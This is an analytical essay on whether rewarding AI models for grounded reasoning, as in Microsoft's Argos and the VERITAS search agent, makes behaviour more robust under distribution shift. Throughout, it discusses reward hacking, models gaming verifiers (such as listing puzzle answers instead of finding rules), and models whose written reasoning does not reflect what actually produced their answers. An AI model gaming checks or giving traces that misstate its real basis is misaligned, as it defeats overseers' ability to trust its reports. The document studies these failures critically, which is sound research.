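# Rewarding correct answers for the right reasons: does grounded reasoning make AI behaviour more robust?

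## What it means to reward an answer for its reasons

In January 2026 Reuben Tan, Baolin Peng and three colleagues asked on the Microsoft Research blog how to train AI agents to be right "for the right reasons", so that the agents stay reliable when their environment or task changes. An agent is an AI system that acts as well as answers, for instance by moving a robot arm or clicking through a website. Their post, Microsoft's *Argos*, presents a system of the same name that rewards a model for pointing to real evidence in images and videos as well as for answering correctly. The researchers were worried about models that give plausible answers without using the visual evidence. For example, a robot might reach for a tool behind an obstacle, or smart glasses might describe an object nobody can see.

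The hypothesis is that if developers train a model on its reasons as well as its answers, its behaviour will survive changes that would otherwise break it. This section uses a few terms and one worked example to explain what would have to be true for that to work.

### Rewards, verifiers and shifts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model produces an output and receives a score for it, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The model's policy is the rule it follows to turn inputs into outputs. Supervised fine-tuning, which often comes first, instead trains the model to imitate example responses.

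An outcome reward depends only on the final answer: 1 if it is correct, 0 if not. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a well-known demonstration of how far this can go. As DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company trained a model, R1-Zero, on whether its final answers were correct and whether it put its reasoning between the required markers, and left the content of the reasoning alone. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. For each question the algorithm drew 16 outputs and compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

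$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 16 outputs earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each, and the reward doesn't favour any output over another, however differently the model arrived at them.

A process reward depends on the reasoning or the steps that led to the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the textbook form, in which each intermediate step gets a score and the reward is the sum of the scores. A trained model that does this scoring is called a process reward model. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) note that the reward in Argos "is not a process reward" in this strict sense, because Argos computes it once, at the end of the whole response. It still fits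 the broader definition because it depends on the reasoning, which is the difference from outcome reward that matters for the claim.

A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its final answer. The verifier is whatever scores the answer or the trace during training. It may be a person, a program that runs unit tests or compares the answer with a key, or another model (a learned verifier). Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a learned verifier can score questions for which nobody has a reference answer. However, its scores are noisier.

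Grounded reasoning is reasoning whose claims are true of the evidence the model received. For a photograph, this might mean that an object is at the coordinates given in the reasoning trace. The idea also applies to medical questions. *FaithMed* (2026) describes a process reward in which a verifier judges, among other things, how the model appraises and applies the studies it has retrieved. However, a claim can be grounded in this sense and still have no bearing on the answer.

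A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a model was trained and those in which it is later used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as safe behaviour across a wide range of circumstances, and distribution shifts are a common reason models lose it. Typically, the model has relied on a shortcut, a feature or method that gives right answers in training but fails afterwards. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differ between hospitals.

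Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the terms of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a model that does this scores well on the proxy reward, which training uses, and badly on the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. MIT's *Week 2*, a page from a course on AI alignment, describes it as getting systems to optimise for what people care about and not "an imperfect stand-in".

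### The red-handled hammers

In this invented example, a developer wants a model that looks at a picture of a tool and answers whether it is a hammer. She has 1,000 training images. By accident, every hammer in them has a red handle and no other tool does.

Policy A goes by colour: red handle, hammer. Policy B goes by shape. Both answer all 1,000 images correctly and score 100%.

The model then moves to a new workshop where colour gives the correct answer only half the time. Suppose 1,000 new images show 500 hammers and 500 other tools, and 250 of each have red handles. Policy A gets the 250 hammers with red handles and the 250 other tools without them right, and gets the rest wrong. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing, while Policy B's stays at 100%.

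A and B gave the same answers on all 1,000 training images, so the developer could not have detected the problem from any outcome reward on those images. Suppose she therefore asks for a reasoning trace and adds a verifier that gives extra reward when the trace identifies the tool by its shape. If A's trace mentions only the red handle and B's identifies the shape, only B gets the extra reward, so training now favours B.

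This fails for policy C, which decides by colour, as A does, but writes that the tool has a flat striking face and a claw whenever it detects red. In training, this description is always true, because every tool with a red handle there is a hammer (we assume they are all claw hammers). C therefore passes the check of its text on all 1,000 images, but in the new workshop it gives the same answers as A.

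| Policy | Decides by | Writes about | Training answers | Check of the text | New workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | colour | colour | 100% | fails | 50% |
| B | shape | shape | 100% | passes | 100% |
| C | colour | shape | 100% | passes | 50% |

The first half of the story has happened to a small, real neural network, which Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on similar pictures could have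 shown which one the network had learned.

Earlier alignment research describes a similar problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) imagines an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or for whatever is red. The paper distinguishes the outer alignment problem, a gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend, from the inner alignment problem, a gap between the training objective and the objective the model has actually learned. The red doors illustrate the second gap, since the reward for reaching a door was correct. Goal misgeneralization is a broader name for this kind of failure, in which the model learns a goal that matches the intended one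 in training but departs from it elsewhere, despite a correct reward. Policy A is much the same case. It is not obviously reward hacking, because one formal definition reported in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* counts a proxy reward as hackable if it scores the worse of two policies strictly higher, and the developer's outcome reward scores A and B equally.

### Four conditions

For a reward on reasoning to make behaviour more robust in the way the Microsoft researchers hope, four things have to hold.

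1. Outcome reward leaves good and bad policies tied.
2. The check on the reasoning tells the good policies from the bad ones.
3. The reasoning that the verifier checks is what produces the answer.
4. The reasons that earned reward in training remain good reasons after the shift.

Condition 1 is about whether the extra reward can make a difference. If 50 of the 1,000 training images had shown hammers with blue handles, A would have scored 95% and B 100%, and outcome reward alone would have selected B. Ties seem to be common in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed that starts training. The models in a set did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on tests designed to probe them under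 changed conditions. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

They also describe a classifier for skin lesions that had come to rely on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink may carry a doctor's judgement that can't be recovered from the rest of the picture, so a model that ignores it can score lower in training than one that uses it. Outcome reward then favours the bad policy, and a reward for good reasons has to outweigh it, which is much harder than breaking a tie.

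The hammer example shows why condition 2 shouldn't be taken for granted. Policy A might write, "The handle is red, so this is a hammer," and the handle is indeed red. A verifier that checks only whether the trace is true of the image will pass both A and B. To separate them, it also needs a standard by which shape counts as a reason and colour does not.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a real counterpart. They gave language models logic puzzles about trains and asked for a rule that explains which go east and which go west, for instance that a train carrying a red car goes east. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, often listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule. A verifier that ran the output on the given trains accepted these lists because they labelled every train correctly. Helff and colleagues then changed only the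 trains' names and ran the same output again, which makes a list fail but doesn't affect a real rule. With GPT-5-mini they counted no such lists at the low setting for reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

They also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening under the verifier that checked only results, but it stayed near zero under the verifier that renamed the trains. All of this evidence comes from one family of puzzles, but the training comparison demonstrates condition 2 very directly, because the model learned the shortcut only under the weaker verifier.

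In the train puzzles, the model outputs a rule and a program applies it to the trains, so only the rule can produce the labels. Most tasks lack this feature, and nothing guarantees that a reasoning trace produced the answer that follows it. Condition 3 is needed to rule out policy C for this reason. Reading C's trace more carefully would not help, since every sentence in it is true of the training images. Checking whether the trace fits the answer would not help either. Argos scores reasoning quality in roughly this way, using a larger model to estimate how probable the answer is, given the question, the image and the trace. A trace about a claw and a striking face, followed by the answer "hammer", would presumably score very well. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing the opposite mismatch,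 in which models trained only for correct final answers reached them through traces that contained mistakes.

An intervention would expose C. The developer could change the handle in the picture from red to blue and ask again. If the answer changes, it depended on colour, whatever the trace contains. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests like this, which compare a model's outputs on matched versions of one input, as contrastive evaluations. Such a test differs from rewarding the reasoning because it examines answers under changed inputs and doesn't need the trace.

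Condition 4 concerns the world after training, not the model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) distinguishes features that become irrelevant after a shift from features that become misleading. Colour is irrelevant in the new workshop, but it would be misleading in a workshop where every tool except the hammers had a red handle, and policy A would score zero there. Shape can become misleading too. If the job changes from naming hammers to finding something that can drive a nail, and the shelves hold toy foam hammers, policy B will pick the foam hammers. Its reasons were true of the images, the verifier checked them, and they produced its answers, but they are not good reasons for the new job.

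The developer decided that shape was the right reason, and she had to decide this before seeing the toy shop. That is fairly easy for a hammer. But Geirhos and colleagues remark that for complex problems people mostly cannot write down the intended solution, which is why they turn to machine learning. Someone who rewards reasons has to specify at least part of that solution, and so faces the outer alignment problem again when choosing which reasons to reward.

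A process reward can also raise a model's scores when none of the four conditions holds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an outcome reward does not show which step caused a success or failure, whereas scoring each step gives the algorithm more information to learn from. A model may then learn faster, and do better on familiar test questions, without its reasons improving. The comparison relevant to the claim is between two models that scored alike before the shift and are tested after it, like A and B in the new workshop.

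## Argos: rewarding visual answers that point to real evidence

When answers are equally correct, as in the hammer example, Argos gives more reward to those whose reasoning points to real things in the picture. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025), another version of the *Adaptive Verifier* paper, applies Argos to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that takes images, video and text as input and writes text. The researchers first taught the model to include coordinates in its reasoning trace, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for getting them right.

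In one Argos training example, the question is how many objects a picture contains. The reasoning trace lists a large brown cylinder at (172, 111), a small brown sphere at (247, 153), a large grey cube at (335, 182) and a small yellow cube at (279, 101), and gives the answer 4. Coordinates like these make a claim to have looked at the picture specific enough for a program to check.

### From a response to three scores

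Argos first extracts the claims. For images, a simple pattern-matching program collects every point and its label. Video traces are messier, so Argos uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the points tied to particular frames and the descriptions of single frames and of events with a start and an end.

The verifier then picks scoring tools to suit the sample. For a photograph, it passes each label to a detector that can search for any object described in words, and the detector draws a box around what it finds. A segmentation model then marks which pixels inside the box belong to the object, producing a mask. For charts and maps, where such detectors may work badly, a model trained to point at things takes the detector's place. Point $i$ gets a score $s_i$ of 1 if it lands on the mask and 0 if it misses, and the grounding score is the average over the $N$ points in the trace:

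$$R_{\text{grounding}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

This check has two gaps. One is the relevance problem from condition 2, because the detector searches for whatever the model has named, which may not be what matters. Another training example asks whether any vehicle has a spare tyre on its exterior, and the only point in the trace is labelled "jeep or utility vehicle". The tools can confirm that there is a jeep at that spot, but the answer depends on the tyre, which has no point.

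The average also covers only the points the model cites. In the counting example, a trace that points to all four objects but gets one location wrong scores 0.75, while a trace that cites only the large cylinder scores 1. The formula does not penalise leaving out evidence or pointing to the same object twice, so a model can raise its score by making fewer and safer claims.

For video, Argos checks points within a frame in the same way. A larger model, GLM-4.5V, compares each description with the frame or run of frames it refers to and returns 1 or 0. An event scores 1 only if the frames clearly show the action and its timing roughly matches. The video score is the mean of two averages, one for frame-level claims and one for events, so a trace with ten accurate frame-level claims and one misdescribed event scores 0.5.

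The reasoning score is the probability the larger model assigns to the answer. That model sees the image as well as the trace, so the probability may be high even if the trace contributes nothing. For example, if the picture plainly shows four objects, "4" is a likely answer whatever the trace contains. Comparing the score with the probability the same model assigns without the trace would show how much the trace adds, but the formula doesn't do this.

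Argos checks the answer in a more conventional way. Multiple-choice answers and short phrases must match the reference exactly, decimal numbers must fall within 5% of it, and a language model judges whether longer answers mean the same thing.

### The gate

Argos combines the three scores with a rule that Tan and colleagues call gated aggregation:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{answer}} & \text{if } R_{\text{answer}} < \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A R_{\text{answer}} + w_G R_{\text{grounding}} + w_R R_{\text{reasoning}}}{w_A + w_G + w_R} & \text{if } R_{\text{answer}} \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

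The threshold $\tau$ is 1, the answer and grounding weights are 1 each, and the reasoning weight is 0.1. A correct answer with half its points right and a reasoning score of 0.8 therefore earns (1 + 0.5 + 0.08) / 2.1, or about 0.75.

| Response | Points right | Reasoning score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | all | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Correct answer | half | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Correct answer | none | 0.8 | 0.51 |
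| Wrong answer | all | 0.8 | 0 |

Grounding can move the reward of a correct answer by up to 0.48, and the reasoning score by less than 0.05.

Suppose these four responses form one group in training. An outcome reward would give the three correct ones 1 each, and training would make all three more likely by the same amount. Under Argos, the group's mean reward is 0.56. The correct answer with no valid points scores below that, so training makes it less likely. The model therefore learns to avoid some correct answers, as well as to prefer some correct answers over others.

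The gate is meant to stop errors by the scoring models from steering training towards wrong answers. It does this well, since a correct answer earns at least 1/2.1, or about 0.48, however badly it scores on the other checks, and a wrong one earns 0. The drawback is that good reasoning earns nothing if the answer is wrong. A trace that locates all four objects precisely and then miscounts them gets the same reward as a wrong blind guess, and if every response in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. Tan and colleagues justify the reasoning score partly by saying that a model sometimes reasons sensibly and then gives the wrong answer, but the gate discards the score in those cases.

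The paper is less clear about how Argos scores a trace that cites no points. The supplement doesn't state a rule, and the grounding formula is undefined when $N$ is 0. In the main text, the verifier chooses tools based on what it extracts from the response, which suggests that it would skip the grounding check, but the verifier's prompt calls for a grounding tool whenever there is an image. If Argos gives missing points a score of 0, a correct answer with a reasoning score of 0.8 earns 0.51. If it drops the grounding term and its weight, the same response earns 1.08/1.1, or 0.98. That is more than a response with half its points right would earn, so the model would often do better by not pointing. Grounding rose under Argos in an experiment described below, which makes it somewhat less likely that Argos drops the term.

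The design also explains why Tan and colleagues don't call this a process reward. Suppose a response cites four points and the third is wrong. A strict process reward would give only the third step a low score. Argos gives the whole response a grounding score of 0.75, and the training algorithm then applies a single advantage to every word, including the sentences with correct points. The model can still learn to avoid the mistake, but only because other responses in the group don't contain it and get higher rewards.

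### Teaching the model to point

Before the reinforcement learning, Tan and colleagues produced about 85,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o listed the relevant objects and events for each question, and Molmo-7B, a pointing model, located the objects. The researchers drew the coordinates onto copies of the images and gave them to a reasoning model, GLM-4.1V, which wrote eight responses to each question, citing the coordinates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a smaller share of the responses. Argos scored the responses, and the researchers dropped any question whose best response scored below 0.7. Only about 3.1% of the responses were usable.

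The filter may be more lenient than that figure suggests. If it uses the same weights as the training reward, a correct answer with a reasoning score of 0.8 passes with only 39% of its points right. It can also miss false statements that have no coordinates. In one published example about a world map, the trace refers to "the second image (with coordinate overlays)". GLM-4.1V was given this second image, but Tan and colleagues left the marked-up copies out of the fine-tuning, so their model learned from a trace that describes an image it never receives.

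The reinforcement learning used only about 4,500 samples. When the finished model does well, the reason could therefore be the reward or the much larger set of examples used earlier in training.

### The benchmark results

The main results compare the finished model with the original Qwen model and with Video-R1, another model built from that Qwen model. In *Video-R1*, Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Qwen model on 165,000 written reasoning traces, then ran reinforcement learning on a pool of 260,000 image and video questions. Tan and colleagues measured all the figures below, which are percentages of questions answered correctly or tasks completed.

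| Test | What it involves | Original model | Video-R1 | Argos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 14 kinds of visual perception task | 54.4 | 49.0 | 56.0 |
| MindCube (tiny) | working out a layout from a few views | 34.9 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| CV-Bench | spatial relations, counting, depth | 77.0 | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| CV-Bench (3D) | depth and distance | 77.9 | 57.2 | 82.0 |
| CounterCurate | left and right, up and down | 61.4 | 63.6 | 85.3 |
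| HallusionBench | illusions and invented details | 42.4 | 25.8 | 46.6 |
| SugarCrepe | subtly wrong captions | 85.2 | 79.9 | 86.4 |
| EB-Alfred | simulated household tasks | 1.9 | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| EB-Habitat | simulated rearranging of objects | 9.0 | 16.2 | 20.7 |
| LIBERO | simulated robot arm | 80.1 | 83.5 | 84.2 |

Argos has the highest figure in every row, but the size of its lead varies a lot. Tan and colleagues write that it beats the original model on BLINK by over 12%, whereas their table shows a gain of 1.6 points. The gains on CounterCurate and the household tasks are large, but the model still fails 85% of EB-Alfred tasks and completes 0.7% of the long ones, against 1.3% for the original. Some of the household improvement is possible without training, since asking the original model to reason step by step raises its score from 1.9 to 5.6 on EB-Alfred and from 9.0 to 12.6 on EB-Habitat.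 On LIBERO, where the researchers trained every model further on robot demonstrations, the Argos model scores lower than the original on the spatial tasks (91.2 against 93.6).

These tests use material unlike the training data, so they bear on robustness, but they can't isolate the effect of the reward because the three models also differ in their fine-tuning examples and amount of training data. Video-R1 is also an imperfect example of training on outcome reward alone, because Feng and colleagues added a check. They worried that a model would answer questions about a video from a single frame, so they also asked each video question with the frames shuffled. If the model did at least as well with the frames in order, its correct answers to the ordered video earned a bonus of 0.3.

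That check changes the evidence and looks at the answers, much as repainting the hammer's handle would, and it makes no use of the trace. It has a hole, though. The formula pays the bonus when the two scores are equal, which is what one would expect from a model that looks at one frame and ignores the order. (In their prose, Feng and colleagues require a strictly better score.)

### The counting experiment

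In a smaller experiment, Tan and colleagues took two copies of the model already fine-tuned on the 85,000 examples and trained them further on a small set of counting questions from the PixMo-Count dataset. One copy received the Argos reward and the other received only an outcome reward. During the 15 steps of training, the researchers tested both on 1,500 questions from a different dataset.

Both versions began with about 54% of answers correct and a grounding score of about 0.39. Under outcome reward, grounding rose slightly at first and then fell to about 0.1, while accuracy fell to about 50%. With Argos, grounding rose to just above 0.5. Accuracy with Argos rose slightly and then stayed roughly flat in the researchers' chart, although they write in Microsoft's post that it "improved steadily".

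This is the best evidence in the paper for the hypothesis. The versions had the same starting point and training questions, and the one with the richer reward held up better on unfamiliar material. The gap of about four points is some 60 questions out of 1,500, which is more than the choice of questions would usually produce by chance. But the chart shows only one run per reward, and a second run might have come out differently.

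Accuracy also changed surprisingly little when grounding changed. Outcome reward removed about three quarters of the grounding but lowered accuracy by only four points, while Argos raised grounding by more than ten points and hardly changed accuracy. If the answers had depended heavily on the cited points, accuracy should have followed grounding more closely. The model seems to have reached most of its answers without relying on correct pointing, which raises a concern about condition 3.

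During fine-tuning, the starting model may have seen questions similar to the 1,500 test questions, or even some of the same ones. The test questions came from Video-R1-CoT-165k, the set of written traces that Feng and colleagues made from their pool of 260,000 questions, and Tan and colleagues drew their own training data from the same pool. The test questions were still quite unlike the counting questions.

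In Microsoft's post, the researchers say the version without Argos learned to game the system. Reward hacking seems the wrong name for this, because the outcome reward didn't depend on valid points, so the model didn't need a trick to stop producing them. The chart also omits the two versions' scores on the counting questions, so it doesn't show whether they were tied there, as policies A and B were. A more modest description is that a short run of training on counting made the model worse at other things, and that Argos prevented most of the damage.

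### Removing one score at a time

The supplement reports an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what each contributes. Tan and colleagues again started from the fine-tuned model and trained three versions on about 1,500 samples, this time mixing counting questions with other images. One version had the full reward, one lacked the reasoning score, and one lacked both the reasoning and grounding scores, leaving only the outcome reward. The table compares their results with those of the original model.

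| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, outcome reward only | With grounding score | With grounding and reasoning scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 54.4 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| MindCube (tiny) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| CV-Bench | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| CV-Bench (3D) | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| CounterCurate | 61.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| HallusionBench | not comparable | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
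| SugarCrepe | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| EB-Habitat | 9.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

(The original model's HallusionBench score is not comparable because a different language model graded the answers in the ablation.)

Together, the curated examples and a little ordinary reinforcement learning with outcome reward raise the original model's CounterCurate score by 21.1 points. Adding the other scores to the reward then lowers it by 0.6. On EB-Habitat, the same first step accounts for 9.4 of the 9.8 points gained. So on two of the three tests where the finished model improved most, nearly all of the improvement is possible without rewarding the model for its reasons. On the remaining comparable tests, rewarding its reasons matters relatively more, adding between 0.9 and 2.0 points to gains of 0.5 to 2.6.

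Some of the benefit of fine-tuning is also due to Argos, because it filtered the examples. It is hard to tell how much, because the paper has no comparison with a model fine-tuned on unfiltered examples. But filtering selects good reasoning for the model to imitate, whereas the hypothesis is about rewarding good reasoning during reinforcement learning.

Adding the grounding score alone improves results on three tests, worsens them on four and makes no difference on one. Oddly, adding the reasoning score, which has a tenth of the weight, then improves results on seven of the eight, by up to 3.8 points. The training algorithm might partly explain this. It divides by the spread of rewards within a group of responses, so when all the responses are correct and equally well grounded, tiny differences in the reasoning score affect which ones become more likely as strongly as large differences would.

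It might also be noise. The main Argos model and the ablation's full version were trained with the same kind of reward but different amounts and mixes of data, and their scores differ by 0.3 to 3.4 points on the seven comparable tests. Most of the score differences between rewards are no larger than that. I read the ablation as weak evidence that the full reward helps a little, and as no evidence that the grounding score helps by itself.

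The ablation is also in tension with the counting experiment. When the training samples were more varied, the version with outcome reward stayed close to the others and ahead of the original model on every comparable test. Perhaps a reward for grounding matters most when the training questions are narrow, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

### Pointing without checking

Tan and colleagues conclude that models "invariably collapse" to ungrounded reasoning unless something verifies the image points they cite during reinforcement learning. ViGoRL, the system in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025), is a counterexample, or close to one. Its training required each step of the trace to include image coordinates, but rewarded only the format and the correct answer, regardless of where the coordinates fell. The model still beat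 ordinary outcome-based training by 12.9 points on SAT-2, a test of spatial reasoning, and by 2.0 on BLINK, and people who examined its traces found the coordinates accurate and helpful.

ViGoRL also had a preparatory stage, in which it learned to imitate about 30,000 traces with coordinates, all written by a larger model. Some of these traces included mistakes and their correction. As in Argos, much of the benefit may come from this stage.

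The two groups largely agree about the effects of training on outcome reward alone. Sarch and colleagues counted what a small model did in its traces before and after such training. The number of image regions it examined per question rose slightly, from 1.44 to 1.8, but visual subgoals (such as finding one object first in order to locate another) disappeared from its traces, and it never went back to correct itself. Their explanation is that the model already leaned towards abstract, verbal reasoning, and that the reward strengthened whatever produced correct answers.

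ViGoRL casts doubt on whether the reward has to include the accuracy of the points. A third version in the counting experiment, rewarded for a correct answer and for citing any points, accurate or not, would have helped to settle this. If it had held up as well as the Argos version, the benefit would have come from the habit of pointing. A later section describes a sharper control of this kind, which researchers working on image classifiers ran with irrelevant image regions.

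### When the scoring models are wrong

Every part of the Argos reward except exact and numerical answer checks depends on another model's judgement. If the detector fails to recognise an unusual tool, a correct point scores 0. If it mistakes a toy fox for a dog, the trained model can earn reward for repeating the mistake. The grounding results may have the same problem, because they appear to be measured with the same kind of automatic check as the reward. Some of the rise from 0.39 to 0.5 could therefore come from the model learning what the detector accepts, and even at 0.5 about half of the claims fail the check. Search agents have a similar problem when one language model judges whether a document supports another's conclusion.

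Tan and colleagues offer a theorem to show why combining several imperfect scores should still work. It concerns responses that no alternative beats by a margin of at least $\delta$ on every score at once. If each response has probability $\beta$ of being good in this sense, and training draws $n$ responses and judges them on $m$ scores with noise of size $\sigma$, then the probability that the top-scoring response is a good one is at least

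$$\left(1-(1-\beta)^n\right)\left[1-\frac{n-1}{e^{Cm}}\right], \qquad C=\left(\frac{\delta\,w_{\min}}{2\sigma\,w_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights. The bound improves as the number of scores grows. But Argos has three scores with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, which makes $C$ a hundred times smaller than it would be with equal weights. For a group of eight responses, the expression in square brackets is then positive only if $\delta$ is more than 16 times $\sigma$. The scores run from 0 to 1, so the noise would have to stay below about 0.06, whereas a yes-or-no verdict that is wrong one time in twenty has noise of about 0.2. With the weights actually used, the theorem guarantees very little.

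The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem. It requires each score's errors to average out to zero and to be independent of the errors in the other scores. A detector that regularly mistakes foxes for dogs breaks the first requirement, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such consistent errors because they are rewarded every time. The second requirement is doubtful too. A single misleading image can cause errors in both the detector and the model that scores the reasoning, and the segmentation model works from the detector's box, so the detector's mistakes carry over to it. GLM-4.1V wrote most of the fine-tuning traces and the related GLM-4.5V scores the video descriptions, so a mistake common to both could enter the training examples and then be rewarded.

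## Search and questioning agents: conclusions tied to what was read or heard

Argos checks a model's reasoning against a picture supplied with the question, but a search agent has to find its evidence as it goes. It writes a reasoning step, sends a query to a search engine, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it answers. It can go wrong by searching for the wrong thing or by failing to use what it finds. It may also be able to answer from its earlier training, without needing the search.

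Answering from memory is a shortcut that fails when a fact has changed or the model never learned it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, found signs that outcome reward can encourage this shortcut. They trained a small model with Search-R1, a method that rewards a search agent for matching the reference answer, and accuracy rose on all seven sets of factual questions. But the share of correct answers backed by a retrieved passage fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on one set, Bamboogle, and from 88.3% to 71.8% on another, MuSiQue. The average share across all seven sets, however, rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%.

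Their explanation is about how training assigns credit. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a question and five of them find a passage containing the answer. If four of those five answer correctly and only one of the other five does, the advantages of the five that found the passage add up to +3, so training favours them. If four of the other five also answer correctly, from memory, the sum is exactly zero. In general,

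$$\sum_{\text{found}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the share that found the evidence, $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards, and $\Delta$ the difference in accuracy between attempts with and without the evidence. When memory works as well as reading, $\Delta$ is zero and outcome reward leaves the two tied, as in condition 1. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in medical agents, which retrieve evidence and then guess from memory anyway.

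### VERITAS: three links to check

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to close this gap with VERITAS, which adds rewards for faithful reasoning to Search-R1. They define faithfulness through three links in the agent's record:

- **Thought to query:** the query looks for something the preceding thought needs.
- **Retrieved text to thought:** the next thought uses the text and doesn't contradict it.
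- **Thought to answer:** the last thought supports the final answer.

Existing agents already did well on the link from thought to query. On the NQ question set, Search-R1 scored 0.935 out of 1 on this link, but only 0.685 on the link from retrieved text to thought. A version with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate (48.8% against 48.0%) but much less faithful, scoring 0.241 for text to thought and 0.032 for thought to answer. It often made another query without discussing the text it had just retrieved, until it ran out of turns and had to answer.

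VERITAS therefore gives the link from thought to query a weight of zero and uses the other two:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{text to thought}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{thought to answer}}$$

In VERITAS, a language model scores how faithfully the agent's thoughts reflect the text it read, and a program checks whether the answer appears in the final thought. Unlike Argos, VERITAS gives faithful reasoning a small reward even when the answer is wrong.

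The table shows the most accurate version, which rewards only the answer and the link from the text to the reasoning. The researchers trained every model on NQ and HotpotQA, so the models did not see the other five datasets in training. All figures are percentages.

| Question set | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, with format reward | Accuracy, VERITAS | Text to thought, Search-R1 | Text to thought, VERITAS |
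|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (training) | 48.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 76.2 | 93.3 |
| HotpotQA (training) | 43.7 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 61.4 | 71.8 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 82.1 |
| PopQA | 45.0 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 69.5 | 81.9 |
| 2Wiki | 38.1 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| MuSiQue | 20.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| Bamboogle | 42.5 | 42.5 | 45.6 | 65.1 | 74.4 |

This is close to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. VERITAS beats Search-R1 by only 0.6 points on average on the two familiar sets, but by 2.0 points on the unseen ones. Three VERITAS training runs averaged between 44.2% and 44.6% accuracy, all above Search-R1's 43.1%, so luck in the VERITAS runs probably doesn't explain the lead.

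It is less clear that faithfulness produced the improvement. Accuracy rose most on 2Wiki, by 4.2 points, but faithfulness hardly changed there. On NQ, where faithfulness rose most, by 17.1 points, accuracy rose by 0.4 points. The version with the format reward also beats Search-R1 by 0.8 points on the unseen datasets, although its average faithfulness is only 36.3%.

The timing of the faithfulness reward also matters. In the main runs, Zhou and colleagues used outcome reward alone for the first pass through the data and then phased in the faithfulness reward. Applying it from the start raised average faithfulness from 69.7% to 76.6% but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. They call this reward hacking. They also say the early reward limits exploration, so the agent may also have settled on a cautious way of reasoning before it had learned to search well.

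As with Argos, the final faithfulness scores may be inflated, because the model that produced them also scored the link from text to thought during training. That model agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples.

Even a perfect check of this link would miss an agent that finds the right page, summarises it accurately and then gives an answer it already knew, which is the counterpart of policy C. *Search-G1* (2026) makes this point about "recall after search" and notes that its starting model answered 14% of NQ questions correctly without retrieval. A later section covers tests of whether the answer depends on the trace.

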